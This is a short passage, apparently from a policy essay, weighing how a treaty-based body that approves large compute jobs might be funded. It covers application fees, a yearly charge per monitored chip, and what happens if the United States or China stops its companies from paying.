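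A compute-approval body could also charge for applications, but its budget would then shrink if companies applied less often, so officials might become lenient to keep them applying. A yearly charge on every monitored chip would not depend on how many jobs the body approved. Most of the money would still come from companies in the United States and China, and either government could forbid its companies to pay. To deter this, the treaty could suspend approvals for any country whose companies had stopped paying, though a government that wanted to close the body might accept the suspension.
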